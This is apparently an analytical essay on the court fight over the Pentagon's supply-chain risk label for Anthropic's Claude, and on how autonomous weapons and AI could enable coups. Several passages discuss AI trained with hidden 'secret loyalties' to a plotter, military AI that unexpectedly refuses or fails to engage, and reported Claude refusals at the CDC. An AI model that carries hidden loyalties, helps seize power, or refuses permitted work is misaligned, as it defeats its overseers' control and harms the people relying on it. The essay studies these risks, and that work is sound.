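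Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). As of early December, no decision appears to be public, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work.

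### Why the Pentagon objects to a supplier's limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should be democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but citizens have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". This principle matters more than Anthropic's particular limits, because if Anthropic may forbid autonomous attacks, another supplier might forbid the use of its software to defend Taiwan, perhaps after the armed forces have come to depend on it.

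Michael gave a more practical version of the argument. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would not help a crew with missiles a minute away. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in approving operations beyond its usage restrictions. But a strict ban would not help that crew either, so the practical problem remains whichever account of the meeting is right.

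The Pentagon's other main argument is that a supplier able to alter its model is a risk. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But the evidence before Lin showed that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates.

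Anthropic could still train the next version of the model to refuse more tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Katsas worried a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but a test can easily miss a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances, so the concern is reasonable. It applies, however, to every company that trains an AI model. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

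There is little evidence that Claude had failed the government. Lin described one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

### Why Anthropic wants to keep its limits

Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline uses its product cannot perform safely. A helicopter maker knows how much its aircraft can safely carry, and it can refuse to certify a heavier load without claiming authority over the air force. Amodei told Michael that the company based the limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. At the appeals hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply choose not to buy the model,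 according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The helicopter comparison is limited because an air force can usually decide to overload its own helicopter in an emergency, and the manufacturer can only warn against it. Anthropic wanted a contract that forbade the use altogether. Anthropic's best reply is that bystanders and other soldiers would bear much of the risk if an autonomous weapon failed, without having agreed to it.

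The safety argument also works better for weapons than for surveillance. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei objected mainly that this would violate democratic values, even though it is legal. He could point to opposition in both parties, but Congress had not banned the practice. On surveillance, Anthropic was putting its own convictions, and perhaps the public's, ahead of what the law allows. The company also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so even its position on weapons did not rest only on engineering.

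The two principles are mostly compatible. An elected government can decide how to use force while a company decides what to sell, provided the government has other suppliers. Hegseth said it had many. It is harder to say whether the government may punish a refusal. Designating Anthropic also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company put its losses in the billions of dollars.

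The Pentagon has a fair reason to keep contractors from using Claude in the products they supply to it. If a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon gets Claude's refusals too, even if it never buys anything from Anthropic. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every system separately. But this reason applies only to products the Pentagon uses, and Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin found that he had no legal authority to do so.

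Allowing "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision about autonomous weapons to the executive branch, because no general American law requires a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The argument that elected officials should decide would be stronger if Congress set the limits, since voters choose its members too and a defense secretary could not remove the limits alone.

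### The people a coup needs

An army serves its country's values partly because soldiers can refuse to violate them. A government that wants to use force against its own citizens needs many people to pass on orders, drive vehicles and shoot. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Commanders of several elite units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

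*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research institute Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. As AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. A head of government might insist on military AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders break the law. Someone who helps build the systems might train them to be secretly loyal to him. A few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack their opponents. Davidson also discussed the argument with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

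Secret loyalties are a good reason to worry about suppliers as well as presidents. A hidden instruction in the software of a whole drone fleet would be far more dangerous than the restrictions Anthropic openly wrote into its contracts. The Forethought argument therefore supports the Pentagon's general concern about suppliers who can shape a model, although nobody has shown that Anthropic built a secret loyalty into one.

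A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot fails if any of *n* commanders refuses, and each independently goes along with probability *c*. Then:

chance that nobody refuses = c^n

If each commander has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 commanders needed for a plot obey is 12 per cent (0.9^20). If the plot needs only two, the chance is 81 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real commanders influence each other and many plots can succeed despite a few refusals. But replacing 18 of the 20 commanders with obedient software would make the plot much easier.

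Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools of oppression he identifies: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He worries that swarms could let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

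Better software would resolve the objection about reliability in his February statement, but it would also make a swarm more useful to a government that wanted to attack its own citizens. So even if these weapons become more accurate than soldiers, there will still be a reason to require human approval of attacks. How well this requirement protects citizens depends on how many people must approve. If fifty people can approve every strike by a thousand drones, a would-be dictator needs only fifty who will obey.

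The danger is smaller today than these arguments may suggest. An explosive drone cannot guard a parliament for a month or run a ministry, and people still have to charge, arm and repair it. The danger also depends on the type of weapon. Armed ground robots that could patrol a capital would be very useful in a coup, while a torpedo that hunts submarines is almost useless for one.

### How reliable is soldiers' refusal?

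Soldiers have also obeyed many unlawful orders. A few of the men at My Lai refused to shoot, but enough others fired to carry out the massacre. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and imprisoned him, and other units killed at least several hundred people. One refusal seldom stops a determined government that can find a replacement. Refusal works best when it spreads, as in Moscow, or when a government holds back because it expects its troops to disobey.

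Obedient machines should therefore be compared with real soldiers, who sometimes do the wrong thing. A machine that reliably refused to fire on unarmed protesters would protect them better than frightened conscripts, because it would not fear prison and every copy would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building military AI to follow the law and refuse to assist coups, and inspecting it for secret loyalties.

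Somebody would then have to define "unlawful". Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are obviously unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and engineers might be able to program a weapon to refuse some equally clear orders. Other cases are much harder, and a drone could hardly resolve them in the air. For example, two politicians may both claim to have won an election, with different courts supporting each. Even the Anthropic dispute took months to reach two rulings, which differed on the Pentagon's motives, and the appeals judges disagreed among themselves about the meaning of "manipulate".

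A simple ban on attacks inside the country would not work either. Ukraine has mostly used its drones on its own territory, against an invading army. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many of its soldiers wore no insignia, so a weapon programmed to spare anyone it could not identify as an enemy soldier might have spared them. An enemy who learned the rules that stop a weapon from attacking could also dress or behave to trigger them. This is a version of Katsas's worry about a weapon that fails to engage.

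It also matters who can change the definition. If the president controls it, he can order a software update before he gives the unlawful order. If the supplier controls it, the company gets the kind of power over operations that the Pentagon objected to. On the appeals court's reading, a supplier's reasons make no difference, so a company might even count as a supply-chain risk for training its model, without the Pentagon's agreement, to refuse unlawful orders.

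A legislature could avoid part of this problem by specifying the refusals in law and requiring suppliers to build them in. The law could also require more than one branch of government to approve any change, and give outside inspectors access to the software. These measures would not stop a president whom the legislature and courts no longer restrain, but he would need more people to cooperate, including engineers who could refuse or warn the public.

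### What autocrats gain and fear

Autocrats may gain more than democracies from autonomous weapons, which cannot refuse orders. Many autocrats fear their own armies, so they promote loyal officers over capable ones and set rival forces to watch each other. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, argued in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that such precautions make armies fight worse. Autonomous weapons might let a ruler keep a force both obedient and effective. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries occupied a Russian military headquarters and drove towards Moscow. Few troops on the ground tried to stop them, whereas autonomous weapons ordered to do so would not have waited to see which side was winning.

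A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines has to trust whoever controls the software. A plotter in a human army must persuade many officers, some of whom may report him. In an automated army, a general with the right passwords, or an engineer who has hidden an instruction in the code, might take over many units at once. If Prigozhin had controlled a large swarm of autonomous weapons, he might have needed very few followers. The ruler also needs the weapons to be aligned, because one that misinterprets its orders is dangerous to him even if nobody is plotting.

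Some autocrats may keep people in the loop to maintain control of their armies rather than for ethical reasons. China's Communist Party places political officers alongside military commanders to keep the army loyal to the Party. A force that chooses targets while out of contact fits poorly with that system, so Party leaders might want a trusted headquarters to approve attacks, even though this would make the force slower and more vulnerable to jamming.

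There is little direct evidence about how strong this fear is. Russia has apparently sent out V2U drones that nobody could control after launch, so the fear has not stopped it from using small autonomous weapons. But a drone that explodes on its first attack, hundreds of kilometres from the Kremlin, poses almost no threat to the government. Fear of losing control is more likely to affect decisions about large, reusable armed systems that could reach the capital.
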